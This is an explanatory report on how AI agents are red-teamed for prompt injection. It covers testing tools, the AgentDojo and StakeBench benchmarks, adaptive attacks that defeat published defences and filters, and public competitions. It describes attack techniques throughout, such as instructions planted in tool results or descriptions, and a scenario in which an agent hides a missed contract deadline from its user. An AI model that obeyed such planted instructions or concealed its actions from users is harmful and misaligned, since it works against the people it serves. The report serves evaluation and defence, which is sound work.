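Promptfoo began in 2024 as a framework for evaluating prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). It grew into a platform that tests applications for prompt injection, data leaks, jailbreaks and unsafe use of tools. Developers can set it to run whenever they change their code. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company, so a seller of models now owns a tool that customers may use to test those models. The code is open source, so outsiders can still inspect it.

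Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists the versions that were current on GitHub, where all three projects publish their code, on 9 November:

| Tool | Owner | Latest release | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | Scanning a model with ready-made attacks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | Scripting attacks over several messages |
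| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | Testing an application after each change |

The index advises buyers to check that a tool can attack the real application, not just the bare model, and can plant attacks in documents, web pages and tool results.

### How AgentDojo scores usefulness and hijacking

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind CAISI's repeated-attempt experiment, comes from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has four simulated environments: Workspace (which includes email), Travel, Slack (workplace messaging) and Banking. A single test runs as follows:

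1. The software fills an environment with invented data and gives the agent a legitimate user task, such as summarizing an article and sending the summary to a colleague.
2. It hides an attack in data that one of the agent's tools will return. The attack asks for a different action, called the injection task.
3. The agent calls tools until it considers the user's request complete.
4. Code inspects the environment and the record of tool calls to check whether the agent completed the user task, and whether it completed the injection task.

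*SecOPD* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test a defence, lists three scores: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks in which the agent completed the injection task. An agent that completes the user's task under attack but also obeys the attacker raises the last two scores. The separate scores also reveal an agent that resists every attack by doing nothing, because all three of its scores would be zero.

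The AgentDojo benchmark originally had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *CommandSans* (2025). Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of user and injection tasks across four environments: 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. Because the split is uneven, the average attack success rate depends on how the environments are weighted. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues tested 13 models and found that attacks in tool results succeeded 10% of the time in Workspace and 58% in Slack. The average was 37.5% with the four environments weighted equally, but would be about 25% if they were weighted by their number of pairs in version 1.2.1.

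### Why the final state is better evidence than the reply

An agent's reply can misreport what it did, so code that checks the simulated outbox or bank balance directly provides stronger evidence. Such code also gives the same verdict every time on the same record, and can distinguish an attempted action from a completed one. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completing it.

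A state check can still apply the wrong rule. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found such mistakes in AgentDojo. The check for the article summary required the colleague's inbox to gain exactly one message, so an agent that sent the summary and a second message failed. In other tests, the attack text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could have finished the task. After the team corrected these problems, GPT-4o's usefulness under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

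They found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, another set of tests for agents. At each step of a task, the agent chose its tools, and the benchmark then added one controlled by the attacker. If the agent used that tool, the attack counted as a success. When they let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the success rate fell from 74% to 9%, so most of the original successes came from the way the benchmark supplied the tools.

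A third benchmark, InjecAgent, has 1,054 test cases. Its tool results are prewritten, which makes it easy to run, but it can't measure whether a defence leaves the agent useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent or the Agent Security Bench figures in future evaluations, and they recommend using their corrected version of AgentDojo.

### The tasks CAISI added

CAISI also spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. It added injection tasks for three serious harms that the benchmark had not covered: running malicious code, stealing data in bulk and phishing. The repeated-attempt experiment included tasks of all three kinds. For the code task, the agent can run commands on an isolated Linux system that stands in for the user's computer. One data-theft task is to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The phishing emails contain a link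 that supposedly leads to meeting notes.

CAISI often got the agent to follow the malicious instructions in all three areas. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but the tasks are still useful. *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), an official record under CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, notes that the original project has since adopted the data-theft tasks and most of the bug fixes. CAISI's version also removes some low-quality tasks.

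### Results from 2026

Sakib and colleagues ran their tests on AgentDojo in 2026. They put exactly the same attack text in one of two places, either in the result that a tool returned or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. An outsider can often influence a result by sending an email or editing a web page. To change a description, an attacker usually has to supply the tool or tamper with it. These are the average success rates across the four environments for five of the 13 models:

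| Model | Attack in tool result | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 49% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |

None of the 403 attacks placed in tool results succeeded against GPT-5.4. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.7%. This limit applies only to attacks in tool results. The same text placed in a tool description succeeded in 18% to 41% of attempts, depending on the environment.

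The change of location also reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so a customer could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests about which of two models is safer. For most models, though, testing only tool results did not hide a large risk. The median gap between a model's rate for tool results and the higher of its two rates was 1.4 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 had the largest gaps. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of attack text, so other wording might produce a different order.

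How well a defence works can also depend on where the attack is placed. On a subset of the Banking tests, repeating the user's request to the model lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18% to 10%, but the rate for attacks in tool descriptions stayed above 50%. A filter blocked every attack in both places by withholding tools the task didn't seem to need, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 65% to 27%.

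These rates are for agents. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports much lower rates for harmful requests sent to the model alone. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. The strongest family of attacks worked for 8.8% of attack goals on Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. These attacks adapt to the target, so the figures don't come from a fixed suite. Success rates also varied widely by topic. On Fable 5.1, for example, attacks that sought help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time.

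### The same attacks on weaker and stronger applications

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested how much a developer can achieve by changing the application around a model, which model comparisons do not show. It used three purpose-built applications. The first was a chatbot with basic safety instructions. The second used the same model with a longer system prompt that warned against injection and listed triggers for refusal. The third added a document search to the second, with some documents off limits to the user.

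Jannawar assembled 279 prompts from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and published research. A GPT-4o judge labelled each response a success, a possible success or a failure. Eighty-two prompts were for document search and didn't apply to the first two applications, a basic chatbot and a hardened one. Of the remaining 197, the judge marked 111 (56%) as successes or possible successes against the basic chatbot and 38 (19%) against the hardened one. The headline figures in Jannawar's thesis, 39.8% and 13.6%, are too low because they divide by all 279 prompts.

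| Type of attack | Prompts | Basic chatbot | Hardened chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 25 | 72% | 32% |
| Injection inside a story | 25 | 76% | 20% |
| Disguised or encoded injection | 25 | 68% | 36% |
| Requests for sensitive data | 52 | 46% | 8% |

The hardened system prompt therefore reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds, but many still succeeded. Jannawar interprets the results as evidence that encoding gets around the hardened prompt's filters. However, encoded attacks succeeded nine times out of 25, compared with eight for direct injection, a difference that chance could easily explain.

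For the third application, Jannawar planted ten unique strings in restricted documents, and four appeared in responses, which is clear proof of a leak. The application's overall rate is less reliable because the main table lists only 99 outcomes, although 249 prompts applied to the application.

The thesis also contradicts itself about the judge's mistakes. People checked 91 of the judge's labels and disagreed with five. The thesis states that none of these mistakes turned a failure into a success or the reverse, but its table lists two responses that the judge marked as successes and the human reviewer marked as failures. It also describes some results as "expected", so it is unclear whether that text predates the tests. A few wrong labels would not eliminate the gap between the two chatbots, but they could change the results of the smaller comparisons.

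Jannawar also compared automated and manual testing of the hardened chatbot. The software recorded 34 clear successes in about 18 minutes, while an hour of manual testing produced 16, including one finding that the software had missed. In another test, software rewrote attacks round by round and succeeded against all three applications within five rounds. Jannawar argues that this method defeats targets that resist the whole fixed library, but none of the three applications had resisted the whole library, and each had only one run.

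### Who an attack harms

A single success rate also does not show whom a successful attack harms. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop where attacks can harm the user, a seller or the platform. The attacker can change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The team built 264 cases from 22 attack templates and ran each case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs. The agents combined two browser systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

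Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent. Attacks aimed at users succeeded about half the time and disrupted the user's task in only 19% of runs. For instance, an agent might buy the attacker's preferred product when the user had asked for something similar, and the user might never notice. Attacks aimed at sellers, such as false reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the task in 35% to 39%. A company that only checked whether its agents finished their tasks would miss many of the attacks on users.

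Wang and colleagues also describe harm to the platform as a nearly universal by-product of attacks. This is partly due to their definitions, which count every indirect attack on a user or seller as an attack on the platform too.

The results support testing whole applications. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, so no one could have predicted the effect by testing either model alone.

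An agent may also escape an attack because it isn't capable enough to reach it. In one set of tests, attacks on BrowserUse succeeded in 71% of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97% of runs that started at the hostile text. Records of the runs suggest that the difference came from agents that failed before they reached the attack. A more capable agent might reach it more often, so the attack success rate could rise even if the agent were no easier to deceive.

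A judging model labelled the runs, and its labels for attack success matched people's 91% of the time. The benchmark covers only shopping, and three runs per case are too few to estimate a single template's success rate precisely.

### What fixed suites do well

Fixed suites are best at detecting change. After a repair or a new model version, developers can rerun the same attacks and see which results differ. The company with the email assistant could add every confirmed finding to its own suite and run it overnight after each change to the system prompt. If successful attacks rose from two to 20 in 200 attempts, the developers would learn of a problem before release, even if nobody knew how well the suite represented real attacks.

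Fixed test suites also allow fair comparisons. Sakib and colleagues could isolate the effect of location because they kept the text, the task and the success check the same. Jannawar could compare two system prompts by using the same 197 attacks on both.

### Where fixed suites fail

A defence may stop the attacks in a suite but not slightly different ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove hostile instructions from tool results. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded against it 8% of the time. When the team added seven new templates that disguised the instruction as harmless information, the overall success rate rose to 72%. Against the team's own filter, which rewrites each tool result without suspicious content, the rate rose from 0% to 12.5%. The new templates were also fixed in advance, so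 even adding a few templates to a fixed suite can change whether a defence appears effective.

Researchers call a test suite saturated when so many systems resist all or nearly all of its attacks that it can no longer distinguish between them. The rewriting filter reduced GPT-4o's hijacking rate on AgentDojo from 58% to zero, and GPT-5.4's rate for attacks in tool results was zero even without the filter. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes models' growing resistance to known, static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking. AgentDojo's latest release was in October 2025, so developers have had plenty of time to prepare for its attacks.

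A model may also have seen the tests during training, a problem known as contamination. It could then recognise familiar attacks without being any better at resisting new ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues largely ruled this out for their filter by using models whose training data ended before AgentDojo's release in June 2024. That argument doesn't apply to models trained since then. GPT-5.4's uneven results would fit a model that had learned AgentDojo's usual attacks, but general training to distrust tool results could also produce them. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need new, unpublished attacks of similar difficulty.

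A simulated environment may differ from the application that a company wants to protect. AgentDojo puts the attack in data that the agent will probably read, whereas a real attacker may first have to get past a spam filter or a search ranking. That could make the benchmark's attack success rate too high. A real attacker can also tailor the wording to the target and try again, which could make the rate too low. A model's score on AgentDojo is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to the company's application. The company would learn more by attacking a staging copy of it.

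## Controlled experiments with attacks adapted to the target

An adaptive attacker revises each attack based on the application's response and tries again. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can't show whether a defence withstands this.

### Why a defence against known attacks may fail

Developers usually build a defence by training a model or filter on attacks they have collected, or by writing a warning about common tricks. They then confirm that those attacks no longer work. An attacker, however, looks for text unlike the attacks the developers collected.

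Suppose a filter stops 99% of the possible wordings of an attack. It has a 90% chance of stopping all ten wordings in a test suite, but an attacker who tries 300 unrelated wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Feedback can shorten the search. If the email assistant drafts a message to the attacker but doesn't send it, the attacker knows that part of the attack works and can revise the rest. A wording that gets past the filter may keep working, including against other companies that use the same filter.

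*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive", which can both apply to the same attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, and an iterative-adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing the target's responses.

### Testing new attacks on unseen tasks

CAISI's experiment with repeated attempts was part of a wider set of tests on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. To find out whether it would also resist new attacks, CAISI organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The teams developed attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, then tested them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

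Without the held-out tasks, some of that increase could have been luck. Suppose a team tries 50 attack texts on the same 20 tasks, and each text has an independent 11% chance of success on each task. The best of the 50 will probably succeed on at least six tasks, or 30%, and the team might mistake it for a better attack. Its expected success rate on 20 new tasks would still be 11%. An attack can also depend on a detail of one task, such as the name of a file, and fail on all the others. Success on held-out tasks is evidence against both explanations.

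The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although the teams had developed them only for Workspace. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment. The experiment used the same model throughout, so it doesn't show whether attacks developed on one model work on another.

### Newer models

Models released since then are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested agents in simulated business applications, where code checked whether the attacker had reached their goal. Indirect injection using the most effective of three adaptive methods succeeded on 43% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded on 66% or 61% against GPT-5.1, depending on the software around the model. In a separate comparison, the success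 rate was 31% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 82% against GPT-5.1.

These rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's 81% because the tasks and attack methods differ. Kang and colleagues also compared adaptive methods with one another, so their results don't show how much better adaptive attacks work than fixed ones.

Two other sources report similar results. No model proved immune in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan designed with CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is also the name of the filter described in the previous section. The vendor generates the benchmark's tests from real-world attack chains, and its claim is about whether attacks succeed, not how much adaptation helps.

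### Twelve published defences retested

CAISI tested one model, without any added defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences take four approaches:

- Extra wording in the prompt: Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording chosen by an automated search. The team reported success rates of at least 95% against all three.
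- Training on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign alter the model itself. Adapted attacks succeeded in every test of the first two and in 96% of tests of Meta-SecAlign, whose reported rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate program to flag hostile text. The rate was 71% against PIGuard and about 90% or more against the others.
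- Hidden checks: Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks got past Data Sentinel every time and past MELON in up to 95% of cases.

The team tested each defence with the kind of attack that seemed most likely to defeat it, and the benchmarks differed, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences.

Some of the rates also depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The team tested eight configurations on 80 AgentDojo cases, allowing up to 800 attempts per case. The table compares one fixed attack template with the adaptive search on two models from 2025:

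| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

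On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never succeeded, with or without a defence. The adapted attacks succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. A developer who relied on the template could have added any of the seven defences and reported a perfect result, even though the undefended model already resisted it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompt wording do not make a model more robust. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance in 80 cases. The team expects that attacks on GPT-5 Mini would also reach a high success rate with a larger budget.

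The table exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The fixed figures come from a single template, while the adapted figures count a case as broken if any of up to 800 attempts succeeded. Some of those successes may have come from the number of attempts alone. The adapted figures also don't show how often a successful attack would work again. CAISI's experiment is better evidence on both points because the red team finished developing its attacks before testing them on new tasks.

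Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it. Keeping the design secret would therefore have protected only a minority of cases.

Defences that resist attacks can also interfere with legitimate tasks. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as part of a wider defence.

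Adaptive tests need careful judging because a search for high scores can exploit errors in the judge as well as weaknesses in the defence. In one of the team's experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Defences the retest left out

Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on most of the chosen cases were certain to fail. In CaMeL, one of these defences, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model without access to tools reads the outside data. If the plan for summarizing an email has no step for sending one, a hostile email can't add that step.

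The retest is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise hostile text, but it doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues note that defences which fix the agent's plan in advance suit a limited range of tasks. An agent can't follow such a plan if it needs to read a document to find out what to do next. An attacker might also change the data that a permitted step uses, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. For a fair test of such a defence, the team recommends tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads.

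### More successful attacks, weaker defence

Developers also use adaptive attacks to strengthen their models. They run an automated attacker against a model, save the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the attacker with the most successes supplies the best training material.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies against three attacks not used in the training. Two of these were adaptive, with up to about 250 attempts per task.

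At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attacker on 19 of 40 test tasks. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller one did so on 11. The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method. The original method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the attack. The other, supervised training, has it imitate recordings of correct behaviour. The team also trained models on attacks from PIPETTE, its own tool. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

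| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger on both models, yet it produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, which chance could easily explain. Even for the large difference, 19 versus 11 out of 40, the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (33% to 63% and 16% to 43%). The results do not suggest that a larger collection reliably improves a defence, although they do not establish that it makes one worse.

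The sample is small because adaptive tests require many runs. He and colleagues calculate that testing both adaptive attacks on 420 tasks could take 209,160 runs for each defence. They instead chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable and would probably be lower across all 420.

### Why distinct techniques matter

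He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can collect more successes by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they do so by rewarding differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

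A simple example shows why repetition limits the benefit. Suppose attackers use ten techniques equally often, and training on a technique makes the model resist it completely. Training on 7,000 attacks that cover two techniques would leave the model open to 80% of attacks, while training on 700 that cover eight would leave it open to 20%.

To estimate how varied the attacks were, the researchers had one language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into techniques. A second model rated from 0 to 1 how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate set. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE, which rewards a working attack for using a technique not yet in the collection, reached about 0.60.

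PIPETTE's attacks also produced the strongest defence in all four setups. Its collection on Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, so size wasn't the problem. But the collections differed in size and sampling as well as in variety. He and colleagues didn't check the second model's ratings against human judgements, and they don't claim that lack of variety fully explains the weaker defences.

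Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, advises that when a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers should ask how many were really the same attack. Likewise, if 300 hostile emails in a security assessment all use one technique, the report should describe one weakness with 300 examples. Otherwise, a developer could block 290 of them and appear to have fixed almost everything. Variety among the attacks matters less when the fix is a limit outside the model, such as a mail tool that rejects every outside address.

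### Whether a hardened model resists adaptation

PIPETTE's full training method produced some of the lowest attack success rates in these adaptive tests. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 28 of the 40 tasks before training and 2 afterwards. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the number fell from 37 to 4.

The study also shows that fixed tests can hide a difference between defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both PIPETTE and SecOPD, an earlier training method. The stronger adaptive attack succeeded on two tasks against PIPETTE and on 12 against SecOPD.

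However, PIPETTE's creators ran these tests themselves, and the attacker had no instructions tailored to their defence. The model that wrote the attacks was also small, with four billion parameters. Given the results for MELON, a tailored attack would be a sensible next test.

A stronger attacker can succeed much more often. Nasr et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and succeeded in 96% of cases. He et al. used the same kind of search against an eight-billion-parameter version, with the small attacker and a third of the budget, and succeeded on five of 40 tasks. The two studies used different tasks, and the smaller target may have been less able to carry out the attacker's instructions. Even without a defence, the search had hijacked the smaller model on only seven tasks.

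### How many attempts a real attacker could make

Critics can object that these experiments give the attacker too many advantages. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and say their aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". Their automated attacker could see the target's outputs and, when a filter was in place, the filter's confidence score. In the PIPETTE study, the attacker could see every tool call. A stranger who emails a company's assistant usually sees only whether a reply arrives. The company might also notice hundreds of odd messages, and a provider could suspend the account that sent them.

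There is good reason not to treat an adaptive success rate as a forecast of real break-ins, but less reason to ignore it, because the successful searches were often short. The median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues tested. Most searches gained little after 100 to 200 attempts. The medians leave out searches that never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

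Attackers could also practise on a copy of the target. They could buy the same product, or build a similar assistant around the same commercial model, and revise the attack there with a full view of the responses. The victim would receive only the finished version. CAISI found that attacks developed in one environment worked in three others, which makes this plausible. A criminal group could also spread the effort of one search over many victims. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

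The threat model should therefore include two limits, one on practice and one on delivery. For an outsider attacking the email assistant, practice is limited mainly by time and money, while delivery is limited by how many strange emails they can send before someone at the company investigates. An employee with access to the chat box has less need for a copy to practice on, because the real assistant's answers provide feedback, but the company's logs link every attempt to that employee's account.

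Testers can measure the two stages separately. For the email assistant, they might allow 250 practice attempts for each of six attack goals on a staging copy, where they can see its responses and tool calls. At 90 seconds per attempt, all 1,500 would take 37.5 hours of computer time. They would then stop revising and send the best attack for each goal 20 times to a second copy with different employees, messages and documents. If an attack succeeded in three of those 20 deliveries, the report would give both that result and the 250 practice attempts. The owner could then judge whether the attackers in the threat model would have the patience to practice that much.

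## Public competitions with human testers

Public competitions recruit hundreds or thousands of people to attack models and pay those who succeed, whereas the adapted attacks in the previous section came from automated searches or small teams of experts. CAISI considers these competitions a key way to learn how models withstand attackers who keep inventing new methods. Much of the published evidence comes from contests that the security company Gray Swan runs on its Arena website. Gray Swan reports that 631 people made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models in its first contest, in autumn 2024. The two contests with the most detailed results tested agents.

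### How a competition works

The organisers write a set of scenarios, each with a simulated application and a goal for the attacker. In one scenario from 2025, the application is a medical clerk that holds 100 patients' records and is allowed to look up only the current user's record. Contestants succeed if it shows them another patient's record.

A contestant picks a scenario and a model, writes an attack, reads the response and tries again. The models appear under code names, which makes it harder to favour or avoid a particular company's. The rules of the 2025 contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, provided for instant verdicts from AI judges and appeals to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The rules also banned automated tools and forbade contestants to share successful attacks until 30 days after the contest.

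The prize pool was $171,800. Half of it went to the contestants who broke the most combinations of model and scenario. Each combination counted once per person, and ties went to the faster contestant. Another $45,000 was split in proportion to each contestant's number of successful attacks. The first person to reach every goal in a weekly round against a given model won a $300 bonus, and $10,000 was set aside for examples of models refusing harmless requests.

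Organisers differ on who may see the attacks afterwards. After its 2026 contest, Gray Swan gave the full data to CAISI and the UK institute. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models. The public received the test software and 95 attacks on one open model, all of which had failed against every closed model. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a Microsoft-led contest with 839 participants, published all 208,095 distinct submissions. Participants attacked specific defences, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Full publication lets outsiders judge the attacks again, but it also lets criminals copy them and developers train on them, which makes the data less useful as a future test.

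### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, across 22 models and 44 scenarios, to get agents to leak confidential data, adopt a harmful aim, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

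Gray Swan (2025) published the totals by model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (1,613 of 110,089 attempts, or 1.5%) and most often against Llama 3.3 70B (4,951 of 76,228, or 6.5%). Seven models remain anonymous at their developers' request, so customers can't find out how those models did.

Zou and colleagues also give success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct ones and 12.7% overall. The overall rate doesn't match their other figures, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4% and no model's rate was above 6.5%. The averages may leave out some attempts, but Zou and colleagues don't explain the difference. The finding that indirect attacks worked more often is therefore safer to rely on than the size of the gap.

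After the contest, the team selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten. These rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once. Some attacks needed little change to work elsewhere, and one template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

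### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the second contest, which covered only indirect injection. It added the requirement that the agent carry out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The contestant writes part of a marketing email that must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. Agents usually keep a log of their actions, but few users read it.

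Code checked whether the agent had taken the action. A judging model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based the pass mark on earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Two of the 41 scenarios used only the judging model. Seven used only the code, so attacks could count without any check on the reply.

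| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar overall rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable, because the models, goals and definition of success all changed.

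In 2026, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, attacks worked in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. This order varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

The concealment rule makes the headline rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment rule in about 53% of those, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in no more than 3% of attempts, and its reply met the rule in 24% of those. If an email assistant forwards a private file and then tells the user, the file has still leaked. A security assessor would count that as a successful attack, though the company could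 respond sooner.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had first broken:

| Model the attacks first broke | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on each of the rest |
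| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against resistant models thus tended to work on weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. Zou and colleagues had found the same tendency in 2025, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit a more basic flaw in how models follow instructions.

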